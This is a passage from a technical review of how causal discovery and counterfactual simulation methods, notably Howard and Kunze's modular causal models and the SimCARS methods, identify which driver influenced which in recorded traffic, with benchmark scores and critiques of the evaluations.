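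Every scene included an independent third car, and the only correct causal link was always from the lead car to the follower. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that a method reports).

Multivariate Granger and TiMINo scored close to a perfect 1.0 on the synthetic scenes. The best score on real data was about 0.565, from DYNOTEARS. A method that always found the real arrow would score 0.67 if it also reported one false arrow and 0.5 if it reported two. Tossing a coin for each of the six possible arrows would average about 0.24. Howard and Kunze called the real-data result unacceptable for driving. Even that result overstates how well the methods would work in a vehicle, because they reported each method at its best settings for each dataset, and the best settings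 for new traffic would not be known in advance.

Howard and Kunze (2023) found that the best method beat random guessing by only about 0.2 on highD. Their paper, *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, proposes simulating alternative events instead. Some methods were also slow. Multivariate Granger took an average of 6.6 seconds per scene, which is too long for a vehicle deciding whether to change lanes, while DYNOTEARS took 0.4.

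Howard later reran the benchmark with a stricter filter for highD, which left 115 scenes. In these scenes, no car changed lanes and the follower came within 10 metres of the lead car. Some scenes had several independent cars, which gave the methods more chances to produce false links. The table shows the best F1 scores for one or more methods of each kind.

| Method | Kind | Synthetic | Lyft | highD |
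|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate Granger | Compares two forecasts | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| PCMCI | Constraint-based | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CD-NOD | Constraint-based, allows for change | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| TiMINo | Noise-based | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| DYNOTEARS | Score-based | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Random guessing | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

For highD, Howard checked only whether a method had linked the right pair of cars, because the filter could not establish which car was responding to the other. The random score of 0.44 is what coin tosses would produce if the other two columns also ignored direction, so the 0.66 on Lyft is probably not an improvement on the earlier 0.565. The thesis still gives 0.565 as the best real-data score, which does not match its table. On highD, DYNOTEARS linked the right pair in 80% of scenes, but on average about seven in eight of the links it reported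 were false.

The methods did better on Lyft's city streets than on highD's motorway, filmed from above, even though Lyft's measurements are noisier and traffic lights can act as confounders by stopping several cars at once. Howard suspects that the hand-picking of scenes explains the difference, since a person choosing scenes will notice a car braking to a stop and miss a gentle adjustment. If so, the highD scores are the better guide to ordinary motorway driving.

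### Few interactions, and changing ones

Howard and Kunze give two main reasons for the gap between synthetic and real scenes. One is that drivers seldom interact. Each real scene lasted about 30 seconds or less and contained at most a few interactions within the convoy. If the follower responds to the lead car for 3 seconds out of 30, nine tenths of the readings contain almost no evidence of the causal link.

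The dataset in *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent indication of how rare interactions are. Experts annotated what caused each relevant action in 2,066 driving clips of 20 seconds each. They recorded about 3,700 causal links, or 1.8 per clip, and some of these run from a traffic light or a row of cones rather than from another driver. The synthetic convoy had about four interactions in 20 seconds.

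The other reason is that human drivers do not react the same way each time. Suppose a follower takes half a second to respond to one slowdown and a second and a half to respond to the next. A regression fitted to the first response would put its weight on b<sub>5</sub>, and one fitted to the second on b<sub>15</sub>. A single regression for the whole scene has to fit both responses, so it forecasts both badly. The synthetic follower always took half a second, so this problem did not arise.

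The direction of influence can also change. In Howard's example, the lead car slows and the follower brakes. The follower then starts to tailgate and the lead driver speeds up, so a single arrow can't describe the whole scene. CD-NOD was designed for changing data, but it allows only the strength of a link to change, not its direction or delay. It did no better than random guessing in any column of the table.

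This also raises doubts about the original benchmark's answer key, which counted any arrow from follower to lead car as an error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, treated that influence as an open question. Using highD, they compared drivers followed within one second with drivers who had at least three seconds of space behind them, matching cases in which the car ahead behaved similarly. If tailgating does make some lead drivers speed up, a few of the links the original benchmark counted as errors were real. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) largely excludes this influence from its simulated test data by restricting what each driver can see.

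Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark did not test them separately. Real scenes also had more measurement noise, and the synthetic follower obeyed a linear rule, which suits methods that fit linear relationships. Testing the methods on synthetic scenes with one interaction instead of 12, or with a varying delay, would show how much each factor matters.

### Work since the benchmark

Researchers have since applied causal discovery to traffic in several ways, mostly on problems easier than the convoy test. *CARGO* (2026) simulated three vehicles, A, B and C. A influenced B, B influenced C, and a hidden common factor also acted on the vehicles. When the method did not model this factor, it frequently reported all four of the links that did not exist. Modelling the factor removed many of the false links and kept most of the real ones. This is progress on confounding, but because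 the vehicles were simulated, it does not show that the method works with human drivers.

More data helps when the question is general enough. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) applied a method related to PCMCI to an hour of simulated data for each of its scenarios, in which a robot moved among people. The graph matched the researchers' expectations, but it concerned how crowded each place was, not which person had reacted to the robot. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026) also searched dashcam data for links between general conditions, such as weather, time of day and traffic density.

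Other studies work closer to individual manoeuvres but have no independently known causal links to check their results against. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) forbade any arrow from a lane change back to the traffic conditions before it, then checked that the learned graph contained none. This confirms that the software applied the rule, but not that the other arrows are right. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used LiNGAM to build graphs of test scenarios and judged them by their fit to the data, although a wrong graph can also fit well.

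Some prediction researchers label influence by rule instead of learning it from data. Under one rule described in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025), if two paths cross, whoever reaches the crossing point first influences the other. This is easy to apply, but the second driver might have arrived later even without the first driver's influence.

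Controlled experiments remain possible away from traffic. In *Data-Driven Causal Discovery for Pedestrians-Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle Interactions With eHMIs*, Liu, Li and colleagues had 42 people walk across the path of a robotic wheelchair in a ten-metre-square indoor area. The wheelchair always moved in the same way, at no more than 1.67 m/s, while the researchers varied the messages on its display and speaker. They then used a form of LiNGAM to link the participants' questionnaire answers to their walking times. An earlier version of the study with 18 people had produced some unstable links, even though the encounters were so uniform.

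Nobody appears to have solved the convoy test on real traffic with a newer observational method. Some methods do allow causal relations to change. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025), for example, presents one that looks for graphs that differ between hidden conditions. But its introductory example uses a grid of 10,000 locations, whereas a 30-second driving scene has 300 readings per car. Realistic tests are also scarce outside driving. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, who built a large benchmark called CausalRivers, note that researchers frequently evaluate causal discovery on synthetic data and only a few real examples.

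The *CASCADE* annotations could be a better test for driving, with links that differ from clip to clip. But they are still human judgements, and an expert took between half an hour and two hours to annotate each clip.

Combining many encounters would give the methods more interactions to learn from. *Large Car-following Dataset Based on Lyft level-5* (2023), for instance, separates people following autonomous vehicles from people following human drivers. Researchers could use such data to estimate how followers usually respond and how much their delays vary. But investigators cannot tell from pooled data whether a particular driver braked because of the ego vehicle or a queue further ahead.

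## How can a traffic scene be written as a causal model?

When recordings are too short to reveal who influenced whom, an engineer can write the causal model by hand, as Howard and Kunze propose. They build it from a set of modules, each a small structural causal model (SCM), and repeat the set for every car in the scene.

### From one driver's decision to another's

Suppose the lead car in the convoy is travelling at 25 m/s when its driver decides to slow down.

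The **planner** module represents the driver's decision-making. It combines candidate speeds, lanes and deadlines into a list of possible actions, such as reaching 20 m/s within four seconds in the same lane. It then simulates the outcome of each action, gives each outcome a score, called a reward, and selects the action with the highest reward.

The **controller** converts that action into motor torque and steering. Take invented figures of 1,500 kg for the car's mass, 250 newtons (N) for air resistance and 0.3 metres for the radius of its wheels. The torque calculation is then:

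- acceleration needed: (20 − 25) / 4 = −1.25 m/s²
- total force needed: 1,500 × (−1.25) = −1,875 N
- force needed from the wheels, since air resistance already supplies 250 N: −1,625 N
- torque: −1,625 × 0.3 = −487.5 newton-metres

To steer, the controller projects the car's position a short time ahead and finds the nearest point on the target lane's centre line. It sets the steering according to the angle between the two and how fast that angle is changing.

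The **vehicle dynamics** consist of three nested modules. The outermost models the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and converts torque and steering into forces. The middle module models the car as a rigid rectangle that can move and rotate. The innermost models it as a point mass, whose acceleration, velocity and position follow from the forces. An observer rarely knows the mass of someone else's car, but an error in the assumed mass mostly cancels out unless the cars collide, because the controller multiplies by the mass and the dynamics divide by it.

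The **entity** module places the car in an environment it shares with other cars. It adds up air resistance and any collision forces, and finds the smallest gap to a vehicle ahead. The gaps and collision forces come from **link** modules, which each handle one pair of cars.

One driver's planner affects another's only indirectly. When the lead car slows, the link between the two cars calculates a shorter gap. The follower's planner then simulates keeping its speed, finds that the gap closes or the cars crash, and selects braking because it earns a higher reward. In the first section's graph, the single arrow from the lead car's speed to the follower's acceleration summarises this chain.

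The same modules can produce different causal links at different moments, whereas a graph with one arrow per influence would have to be redrawn. While the third car stays in its own lane, it does not shorten the follower's gap. If it drifts across, the gap shrinks and the follower's planner responds. The methods in the previous section handled such changes badly.

However, the links carry only distances and collision forces. Drivers also respond to indicators, brake lights, horns and the wave that tells someone to merge, but the modules have no variables for these. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) later used this architecture with a reward in which drivers value the gap in front of them but not the gap behind. With that reward, a tailgater can affect the lead driver only if the planner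 foresees a collision, so the model can't represent a lead driver who speeds up because the tailgater makes them nervous.

Howard and Kunze name three obstacles to building such a system from ordinary SCMs. Engineers cannot easily separate modules once they have joined them, the graph grows with the length of the scene, and the number of vehicles keeps changing. Howard and Kunze add new types of variable to deal with each obstacle.

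### One copy of each variable

Giving every variable a separate copy for each moment soon becomes unwieldy. The highD recordings have a reading every 40 milliseconds, so a 30-second scene has 750 moments. Just three variables need 2,250 copies, and each imagined alternative adds more.

Howard and Kunze keep one copy of each variable and add a clock that all the equations can read. A **previous-time-step variable** looks up another variable's value one step earlier. Leaving out some programming notation, its equation is:

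prev(X) = δ<sub>−</sub> ▷ X ▷ δ<sub>+</sub>

Read from left to right, this means: turn the clock back one step, evaluate X, and turn the clock forward again. A car's velocity then needs only one equation, whatever the length of the scene:

v<sub>t</sub> = v<sub>t−1</sub> + a·Δt

Suppose the follower is travelling at 25 m/s and starts to brake at 2.3 m/s², as in the first section. To find its speed after 0.12 seconds, the model proceeds as follows:

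1. The velocity at 0.12 s depends on the previous velocity, so the clock goes back to 0.08 s.
2. That velocity depends on the one before it, so the clock goes back to 0.04 s and then to 0.
3. The recording supplies the velocity at 0, which is 25 m/s.
4. The clock moves forward again, and each step adds −2.3 × 0.04 = −0.092 m/s. The velocities are 24.908, 24.816 and finally 24.724 m/s.

**Buffer variables** save the model from repeating this work. If a buffer already holds a value for the current time, it returns that value. Otherwise, it computes and stores the value. If someone next needs the speed at 0.16 s, the model goes back only one step.

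Howard and Kunze's description of the memory requirement as constant applies only to the graph. The stored values still accumulate, one per time step for each buffered variable. To limit this, the entity and link modules have no buffers, and the model recalculates gaps and collision forces as needed.

A shared clock also carries a risk, because if equations could use other shared quantities, one car might influence another without an arrow to show it. Howard and Kunze therefore share only the current time and the length of a time step.

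### Why the model avoids loops

Velocity depends on its value one time step earlier, so no value depends on itself, even though velocity and previous velocity form a loop when the calculation is drawn. Howard and Kunze show that any causal method that works on the usual graph, which has a copy of each variable for every time step, also works on theirs.

Two drivers who react to each other do not create a true causal loop, in which two variables determine each other at the same instant. The equations for such a loop might have several solutions or none, and many causal methods do not allow it. Drivers do not create one because their reactions take longer than the interval between readings. Howard and Kunze put the average human reaction time at about 220 milliseconds, or five and a half of highD's 40-millisecond steps. If the lead driver acts at one reading, the follower's response cannot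 appear until about the sixth reading afterwards, so it cannot also be a cause of the lead driver's action.

This depends on the length of the time step. With half-second steps like MotionLM's, one driver could act and another respond within the same step. Autonomous cars may react faster than people, so a scene with two of them could need shorter steps.

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) allows loops instead. It interprets structural equations as mechanisms that turn changes in outside factors into changes in the model's variables over time, so a model can include feedback directly. Howard and Kunze avoided loops to remain compatible with existing methods.

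### Modules that come apart

An engineer can join two ordinary SCMs by replacing an outside factor in one with an output from the other. This discards the outside factor's probability distribution, so the joined model no longer contains what an engineer would need to separate them again. A **socket variable** keeps both options:

U = a value drawn from P(U), if nothing is connected

U = the output of the connected variable, if there is one

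For example, the controller's action input is a socket. When an engineer connects a planner to it, the simulated driver decides what to do. An investigator can also override the planner and choose the car's action. Howard, Hawes and Kunze do this to remove a driver's action from a scene and see who would have behaved differently.

Investigators also need to compare what happened with an alternative that starts partway through the scene. A **time-conditional variable** switches between two inputs at a chosen time θ:

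f(X<sub>0</sub>, X<sub>1</sub>) = X<sub>0</sub> if t < θ, and X<sub>1</sub> if t ≥ θ

If the lead car began to slow at time θ, X<sub>0</sub> can be its real history and X<sub>1</sub> a version in which it kept its speed. The two versions are identical before θ, so the model needs to store that part only once. The planner simulates its candidate actions in the same way.

Howard's thesis gives some evidence that the modules can be reused. It keeps the point-mass module and replaces most of the others to model two people who hesitate because both want to reach the same spot. Unlike in the traffic version, the links carry a repulsive force that represents the wish for personal space. Howard acknowledges that the two applications are similar and that a very different one would be a better test.

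### Vehicles that come and go

The thesis illustrates the third obstacle with an example in which a red car and a green car are present at time 0, a blue car arrives at time 1, and the red car leaves at time 2. If an engineer simply adds and removes modules to match, the model at time 2 has modules only for the green and blue cars. When applied to time 0, that model cannot represent the red car's position and requires a position for the blue car, which has not yet arrived.

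In Howard and Kunze's solution, a module adds each car to a set and has a free socket where the next car can attach. Two time-conditional variables limit each car's contribution to the period between its arrival and the last moment it was present.

| Car | Gate opens | Gate closes after | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | Included | Included | Nothing |
| Green | 0 | 2 | Included | Included | Included |
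| Blue | 1 | 2 | Nothing | Included | Included |

The model at time 2 contains all three cars and gives the correct set of cars at every earlier time. Howard and Kunze call this property **retrospective causal stationarity**, which means that a model accurate for the latest time step must also be accurate for all previous ones. It is weaker than ordinary causal stationarity, which also covers future time steps.

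The proof that the gates preserve this property works forward from the start of the scene. The property holds at the first time step because there are no earlier steps. When a car arrives, its gate opens at the current step, so the car adds nothing to earlier ones. While the car remains, the model keeps moving the gate's closing time forward, and when the car leaves, the closing time stays where it was. None of these changes affects the model's output for an earlier step.

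The proof assumes that the model is accurate for the present, and it covers only arrivals and departures, not a driver who loses patience halfway through the scene and starts to value speed more than distance. It also guarantees nothing about the future, when a lorry might join from a slip road. That is acceptable for an investigator with a complete recording, but not for an ego vehicle choosing its next action.

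Long journeys are also difficult to model because cars that have left the scene remain in the model. Howard notes that the model would keep growing unless something removed the irrelevant cars. The number of links grows faster than the number of cars. If every car has a link to every other, three cars need 6 links and twenty need 380.

### Earlier models

Most earlier causal models of autonomous systems covered a single agent or a single situation. Howard and Kunze's examples include robots alone on a grid and turn-based two-player games. The closest to their own work is *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS* (Maier, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024), which combines data from several sources into an SCM of a driver-assistance system. The model includes interactions between vehicles, in a scenario much like the convoy. But according to Howard, Hawes and Kunze, it is specific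 to that scenario and its equations have to be learned in the simulator CARLA.

One clear advantage of Maier and colleagues' approach is that it supports probabilistic reasoning from incomplete data. Howard lists the lack of such reasoning among the limitations of the Oxford architecture, which treats a car's measured position as exact, although an ego vehicle's sensors only estimate it.

Counterfactual explanations can be produced without an SCM. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates alternative worlds to find what caused an autonomous vehicle's decision. The method identified the causes correctly in a range of simulated scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. Howard and Kunze cite this paper for two reasons to avoid SCMs: time is difficult to represent, and there is no general model of the system.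 Their own extensions address both problems. However, an SCM adds an explicit path from one decision to another that an investigator can inspect.

Kacianka and colleagues concentrated on how a driver can fail. Every variable in their model is true or false, as in this equation for hitting a car in the next lane during a merge:

crash = (no check of blind-spot warning AND no check of left mirror) AND NOT let the other car pass

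The researchers could use fixed rules to convert standard engineering diagrams of brake faults and hacking attacks into equations. The driver model came from a study of how people merge successfully, so they had to work out by hand how each step could go wrong. They call converting human models a "wide open problem". Developing such models takes expensive studies of real people, and crashes are too rare to provide much evidence about failures.

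Kacianka and colleagues' model can represent a driver who fails to see a car, but it has no speeds or distances, so it cannot calculate whether the car behind had room to stop. Howard and Kunze's architecture can calculate that, but its planner has no step for looking in a mirror. If a real driver cut in because they had not seen someone, the architecture could reproduce this only as a deliberate choice by a driver who gave little weight to distance or to avoiding a crash.

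### Hand-written or learned?

Designers can write part of a causal model by hand and learn the rest from data. In *CausalDrive* (2026), they draw a coarse graph and neural networks learn its functions. The route instruction, the map and the ego vehicle's own state determine a nominal path, and surrounding road users affect only how the vehicle carries it out. The nominal path is meant to approximate what the ego vehicle would have done with nobody else around, which recordings made in traffic do not show. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* uses an even coarser graph with three variables: the scene's context, what the vehicle perceives and its plan. This graph can show how context misleads a planner, but it has no separate variable for another driver's decision.

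*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* relies more on data. Experts rule out some parts of the graph, and software learns the rest, along with the equations. The resulting model predicts lane changes with average F1 scores above 95% in the three seconds before a car crosses the lane marking, but the paper does not claim to show "definitive real-world causality".

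Writing the equations by hand has two main benefits. First, confounding in the recordings cannot create a false arrow, because the arrows do not come from the recordings. In the downpour example, a hand-built model may predict the cars' speeds badly, but it will not link the third car to the follower. Second, each variable has a physical meaning, so an investigator can check separately whether the planner, the controller or the mechanics produced an error. A neural network that maps a scene straight to a path has no such separate parts to check.

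The drawback is that simulated people behave as the designer expects. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured this for the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used rule that sets a car's acceleration from the driver's desired speed and the time gap to the car in front. They ran eight-second simulations of difficult scenes with either this rule or a neural network controlling the surrounding cars. The cars' paths scored 0.841 for variety under the rule and 0.987 under the network, almost the same as the 0.988 for recorded traffic. Cars following the rule hit one another less often (0.17% against 0.44%) but hit the ego vehicle more often (2.33% against 1.45%). Peng and colleagues attribute the more frequent collisions with the ego vehicle to the rule's focus on the car directly ahead, which makes cars slow to respond to anything else.

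Howard and Kunze's planner is more flexible than this rule because it can change lanes and compares several outcomes, so the figures may not apply to it. However, it plans only one action ahead, and Howard notes that a manoeuvre such as overtaking would need several. Howard also acknowledges that the results depend strongly on the weights in the planner's reward. For the two hesitating people, Howard assumed that the task came first and gave 0.8 to finishing it and 0.2 to personal space. Although an investigator can see exactly why the simulated driver braked, the real driver may have braked for a different reason.

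Peng and colleagues' results do not prove that learned drivers are better either, because the study judged realism mainly by resemblance to recorded traffic. The merge example showed that this resemblance is an unreliable guide to how drivers respond to an ego vehicle. A fairer comparison would use real merges whose timing did not depend on the other driver, and check which kind of simulated driver slows down in the merges where the real driver did.

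## Can simulated alternatives show which driver influenced which?

Simulating what would have happened without a driver's action can identify close followers on a motorway far more accurately than the causal discovery methods described earlier. It is less clear whether such simulations can show why a driver acted. Nobody knows what the recorded drivers would have done in other circumstances, so researchers have had to score these methods against assumed answers.

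Howard and Kunze published the first of two such methods, SimCARSv1 (Simulation-based Causal Analysis and Reasoning System), in 2023. They published the second, SimCARSv2, with Nick Hawes in 2025. Both search for causal links between actions. A link exists if one driver would not have chosen an action if another driver had acted differently.

### From speeds to actions

A recording contains positions and speeds, so SimCARSv1 first infers when each driver made a decision. It looks for periods in which a car accelerates or brakes at 0.2 m/s² or more. If such a period lasts at least a second and changes the car's speed by at least 1 m/s, the method treats it as one action, with a target speed and a time for reaching it. For example, if a lead car slows from 25 to 20 m/s over four seconds, its action is "reach 20 m/s in four seconds".

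Howard and Kunze chose these limits in preliminary trials and left a proper test of this step for later work. The step matters because an action it misses cannot appear in any link.

The method then takes every pair of actions in which one driver acted before another and tests whether the earlier action caused the later one.

### Four versions of one scene

The test simulates the scene four times, with and without each of the two actions. A driver whose action has been removed keeps driving as they were before it.

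In the convoy example, now with invented numbers, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 8 metres apart. The lead driver slows to 20 m/s over four seconds, and the follower does the same, starting one second later.

| Lead driver slows? | Follower slows? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The gap shrinks to 3 metres |
| Yes | No | The follower hits the lead car after about 3.6 seconds |
| No | Yes | The gap grows |
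| No | No | The gap stays at 8 metres |

The simplest way to compare the four versions is to check for collisions between the two cars. Howard and Kunze call this the agency-based test, because a driver who has crashed can no longer carry out their plans. It reports a link in two cases:

- In the **active** pattern, the follower would have crashed by not responding. The table is an example, since the lead driver's slowing forced the follower to brake.
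- In the **passive** pattern, the follower's action would have caused a crash if the lead driver had not acted first. Suppose the lead driver speeds up and the follower then does the same. Had the follower alone sped up, they would have run into the lead car, so the lead driver's action made theirs possible.

In both patterns, the cars must also avoid a crash in the recorded scene and in the version where neither driver acts. If they would have crashed when neither driver acted, the follower may have had a reason to act whatever the lead driver did, so the test reports no link.

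This test cannot detect influence that has nothing to do with avoiding a crash. If the follower in the example were 60 metres back, the simulated car, which does not brake, would take about 14 seconds to reach the lead car. If the simulation ends before then, the test finds no link, even if the real driver braked because they saw the lead car's brake lights.

A second test was meant to catch such cases by giving each moment a reward from the follower's point of view:

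reward = (1 − e<sup>−T</sup>) × c × (1 − 0.5e<sup>−0.1v</sup>)

T is the time in seconds until the follower would hit something at current speeds, and v is the follower's speed in metres per second. The term c is 1 until the follower collides and 0 afterwards. The test takes the lowest reward in each version of the scene after the follower's action. These are 0.89, 0, 0.93 and 0.96, in the order of the table.

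The test then adds two differences. The first is how much the follower gained by braking when the lead car slowed, which is 0.89 − 0 = 0.89. The second is how much they would have lost by braking if it had not slowed, which is 0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03. The total is 0.92, almost all of it from avoiding a crash. This is above all but the highest threshold the researchers tried, so the test would normally indicate a link.

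For a car that has no effect on the follower, the two differences should cancel. Yet in one of Howard's scenes, the reward test linked every independent car to the follower, probably because removing an action disturbed the simulated traffic in some other way. In Howard's illustration of the method, for example, the lead driver is braking for another car ahead, so removing that action makes the lead car drive into it.

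A hybrid version accepts a link if either test detects one, unless the cars would have crashed in one of the ways described above had neither action occurred.

Howard later concluded that the links found by SimCARSv1 are "not strictly causal". The simulation fixes what the follower does in all four versions, so the lead driver's action cannot influence the follower's choice. The method shows that braking was worthwhile because the lead car slowed, but it assumes that the follower braked for that reason.

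### Working out what a driver wanted

SimCARSv2 lets the simulated follower choose, using the reward-based planner from the previous section's modular SCM. Different drivers want different things, so the method first estimates what this driver valued at the moment they acted. Howard and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Extract the actions, this time with a target lane as well as a target speed.
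2. Return to the moment when the follower acted, and simulate other actions that they could have taken.
3. Fit a set of weights, called a reward profile, under which the simulated actions most like the real one score highest.
4. Use this profile to plan for the follower twice, once in the observed scene and once in a scene where the other driver carried on with their previous action.
5. Report a causal link if the two plans differ by more than a set threshold.

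The reward is a weighted sum of five terms and a constant:

| Term | Formula | What a positive weight means |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 / (1 + e<sup>n</sup>), where n counts the lanes crossed and its sign gives the direction | The driver wanted to move to one particular side |
| Distance | gap ÷ (2 × speed), up to a maximum of 1 | They wanted to be at least two seconds behind the car ahead |
| High speed | e<sup>0.05(v − 31.3)</sup> | They wanted to go faster |
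| Low speed | e<sup>−0.05v</sup> | They wanted to go slower |
| No collision | 1 if the largest outside force on the car is at most 1,000 newtons, otherwise 0 | They wanted to avoid a crash |

The figure of 31.3 m/s, or 70 mph, stands in for a speed limit. (For the collision term, the wording in both the paper and the thesis is the reverse of the formula, but only the formula makes sense as a reward.)

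To fit the weights, the method measures how far each simulated outcome is from the real one. This distance, d, depends on differences in lane, speed, gap, outside force and whether the car completed its action. Each simulated action gets a target score of e<sup>−d</sup>. An action with the same outcome as the real one scores 1, one that differs only in ending one lane away scores 0.37, and one that ends in a violent crash scores almost 0. Linear regression finds the weights that bring the rewards as close as possible to these scores.

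These steps match the three-step counterfactual from the first section. Fitting the profile is abduction, and the profile corresponds to u, the circumstances particular to this driver. The method then removes the other driver's action and predicts what the follower would have done without it.

### Why the profile matters

In the example of the two cars 8 metres apart, the follower can either stay at 25 m/s or slow to 20 m/s. For simplicity, we leave out the lane and low-speed terms and give avoiding a crash a weight of 1. The table compares two possible followers, using the situation five seconds after they decide.

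| What the follower values | Reward if the lead car slows | Reward if it keeps its speed | Causal link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed (speed 0.8, distance 0.2) | Slowing 1.47, keeping speed 0.58 | Slowing 1.57, keeping speed 1.62 | Yes |
| Mostly distance (speed 0.2, distance 0.8) | Slowing 1.17, keeping speed 0.15 | Slowing 1.57, keeping speed 1.27 | No |

The first follower slows only because the lead car does. The second was already closer than they liked and would have dropped back anyway, so the lead driver's action did not affect their choice. SimCARSv1's collision test would report a link in both cases.

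SimCARSv2 can represent this distinction, but a single recording may not be enough to make it. If both followers slow at the same moment and by the same amount, their recordings are identical. The regression then gives them the same profile, so the method must be wrong about one of them. Watching each driver for longer would help if their preferences were stable, but Howard and colleagues fit one action at a time to capture momentary lapses of judgement.

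The profile can also be wrong because it has only five terms. A driver who changes lanes to take the next exit, or to let someone in, has a motive that none of them describes. The regression then gives weight to whichever terms happen to fit the manoeuvre. Howard suspects that this is one reason SimCARSv2 misses some links.

The method compares the two plans with each other rather than with what the driver actually did, so a planner that makes the same error in both scenes will not produce a false link.

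### How the methods scored

Howard and Kunze first tested SimCARSv1 on 3,396 three-car scenes from the highD motorway recordings. The F1 score was 0.649 for the collision test, 0.643 for the hybrid and 0.514 for the reward test. The first two scores were about 0.2 higher than that of the best causal discovery method. SimCARSv1 took an average of 3.16 seconds per scene, and the researchers currently regard it as a tool for analysing events such as accidents after they happen.

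Howard's thesis later compared both versions on the 115 highD scenes from the stricter benchmark:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCARSv1, collision test | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| SimCARSv1, hybrid | 0.790 | 0.896 | 0.773 |
| SimCARSv2 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.749 |
| SimCARSv1, reward test | 0.333 | 0.904 | 0.420 |
| DYNOTEARS, the best discovery method | 0.118 | 0.800 | 0.197 |
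| Random guessing | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.110 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the scenes differ and the second test ignored the direction of a link. For the simulation methods, the F1 score can be lower than both precision and recall because average precision excludes scenes in which a method reported nothing, while the F1 score counts them as zero.

Each scene has one true link, so recall is the share of scenes in which a method found the link. The collision test found it in about 103 of the 115 scenes and SimCARSv2 in about 96. Some of that difference could be chance. The published figures also vary slightly. The conference paper gives SimCARSv2 an F1 score of 0.768, and the text of the thesis gives the collision test 0.851. The collision test ranks first whichever figures are used.

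Surprisingly, the simplest test did best. Howard's explanation is that almost every driver wants to avoid a crash, whereas a reward with several terms has to be tuned to drivers who want different things.

Howard and colleagues cite the large improvement over the old reward test as evidence that their regression captures drivers' priorities, but the improvement could also come from SimCARSv2's different reward terms, its more detailed model of the car or its follower that plans for itself. Running SimCARSv2 with the same fixed weights for every driver would show how much the fitted profiles contribute.

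### What counted as a true link

A program assigned the true links in highD by rule, without anyone asking the drivers what they were responding to. It looked for a car less than 10 metres directly behind another in the same lane, with the lead car more than 20 metres behind the next vehicle. The speed of both cars had to vary by more than 20%. The program treated these two as linked and every other car in the scene as independent. The independent cars had to be in other lanes, with no more than one in each.

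On scenes chosen this way, a program that linked any two cars in the same lane would score a perfect 1.0 without simulating anything. The methods were not given this rule, so their scores still show that they can distinguish a close follower from a car in another lane, which the discovery methods mostly could not. But the test cannot show whether the methods can identify why the follower acted.

The rule also suits the collision test. At 30 m/s, a 20% speed change is 6 m/s, which closes a 10-metre gap in under two seconds. Removing the follower's response in such a scene is very likely to cause a simulated crash, which is what the collision test detects. The collision test's lead might disappear among drivers who leave more room. Howard shows two scenes with gentler speed changes in which SimCARSv2 found the link and the collision test found nothing. Howard picked them because SimCARSv2 did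 better there, so they show only that such scenes exist.

Some of the assumed answers may also be wrong. If a driver slowed down because a car in the next lane was drifting towards them, and a method detected this influence, the scoring would count it as a false link.

Researchers could get better answers from a driving simulator by putting the same person through the same approach many times, with and without the other car's action, and counting how often the person's response changed. This would measure influence directly rather than infer it from lanes and gaps, but it would not show what happened on a particular occasion.

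Any such test has to specify when the change takes place. Chembu and colleagues distinguish "sustaining" causes, which are still acting on a vehicle, from "triggering" causes, which have already had their effect. A green light is a triggering cause for a car that has just passed it. Turning the light red now would change nothing, but the car would not have entered the junction if the light had been red two seconds earlier. Similarly, a lead driver may brake and recover before the follower has finished slowing down. SimCARSv2 handles this case correctly because it removes the whole earlier action.

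### Junctions, merges and overtaking

All of these scores come from cars following one another on a motorway. Howard and colleagues give a few worked examples of other manoeuvres. In one, a car turns right at a junction and another accelerates straight ahead. SimCARSv2 infers that the second driver would have slowed down if the first had gone straight on. Its profile gives weight to speed and distance, which fits that explanation.

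In another example, a driver joins a motorway just after a car in the nearest lane has accelerated. According to the method, without this acceleration the driver would have slowed down before joining to avoid a collision. This kind of influence is the most relevant to an ego vehicle's decision about whether to make room for another driver.

In a third example, the method finds that one driver's lane change led another to overtake on a different side from the one they would otherwise have started towards. Howard calls the alternative plan unusual and notes that the reward contains no legal rule about which side to overtake on.

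In one example, two cars meet at a junction and SimCARSv2 reports a causal link between them that is probably real, but one of the cars veers off the road in both simulated scenes. The model does not define what a car should do where a lane ends or divides, and none of the reward terms penalises leaving the road. This result would still count as a success in an F1 score, which measures only whether the method reported the right link.

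### Explaining the ego vehicle's own decisions

A decision is easier to explain when the decision-maker is software that researchers can rerun. CEMA, the method from Gyevnar and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, relies on this to answer a passenger's questions about what the autonomous vehicle did.

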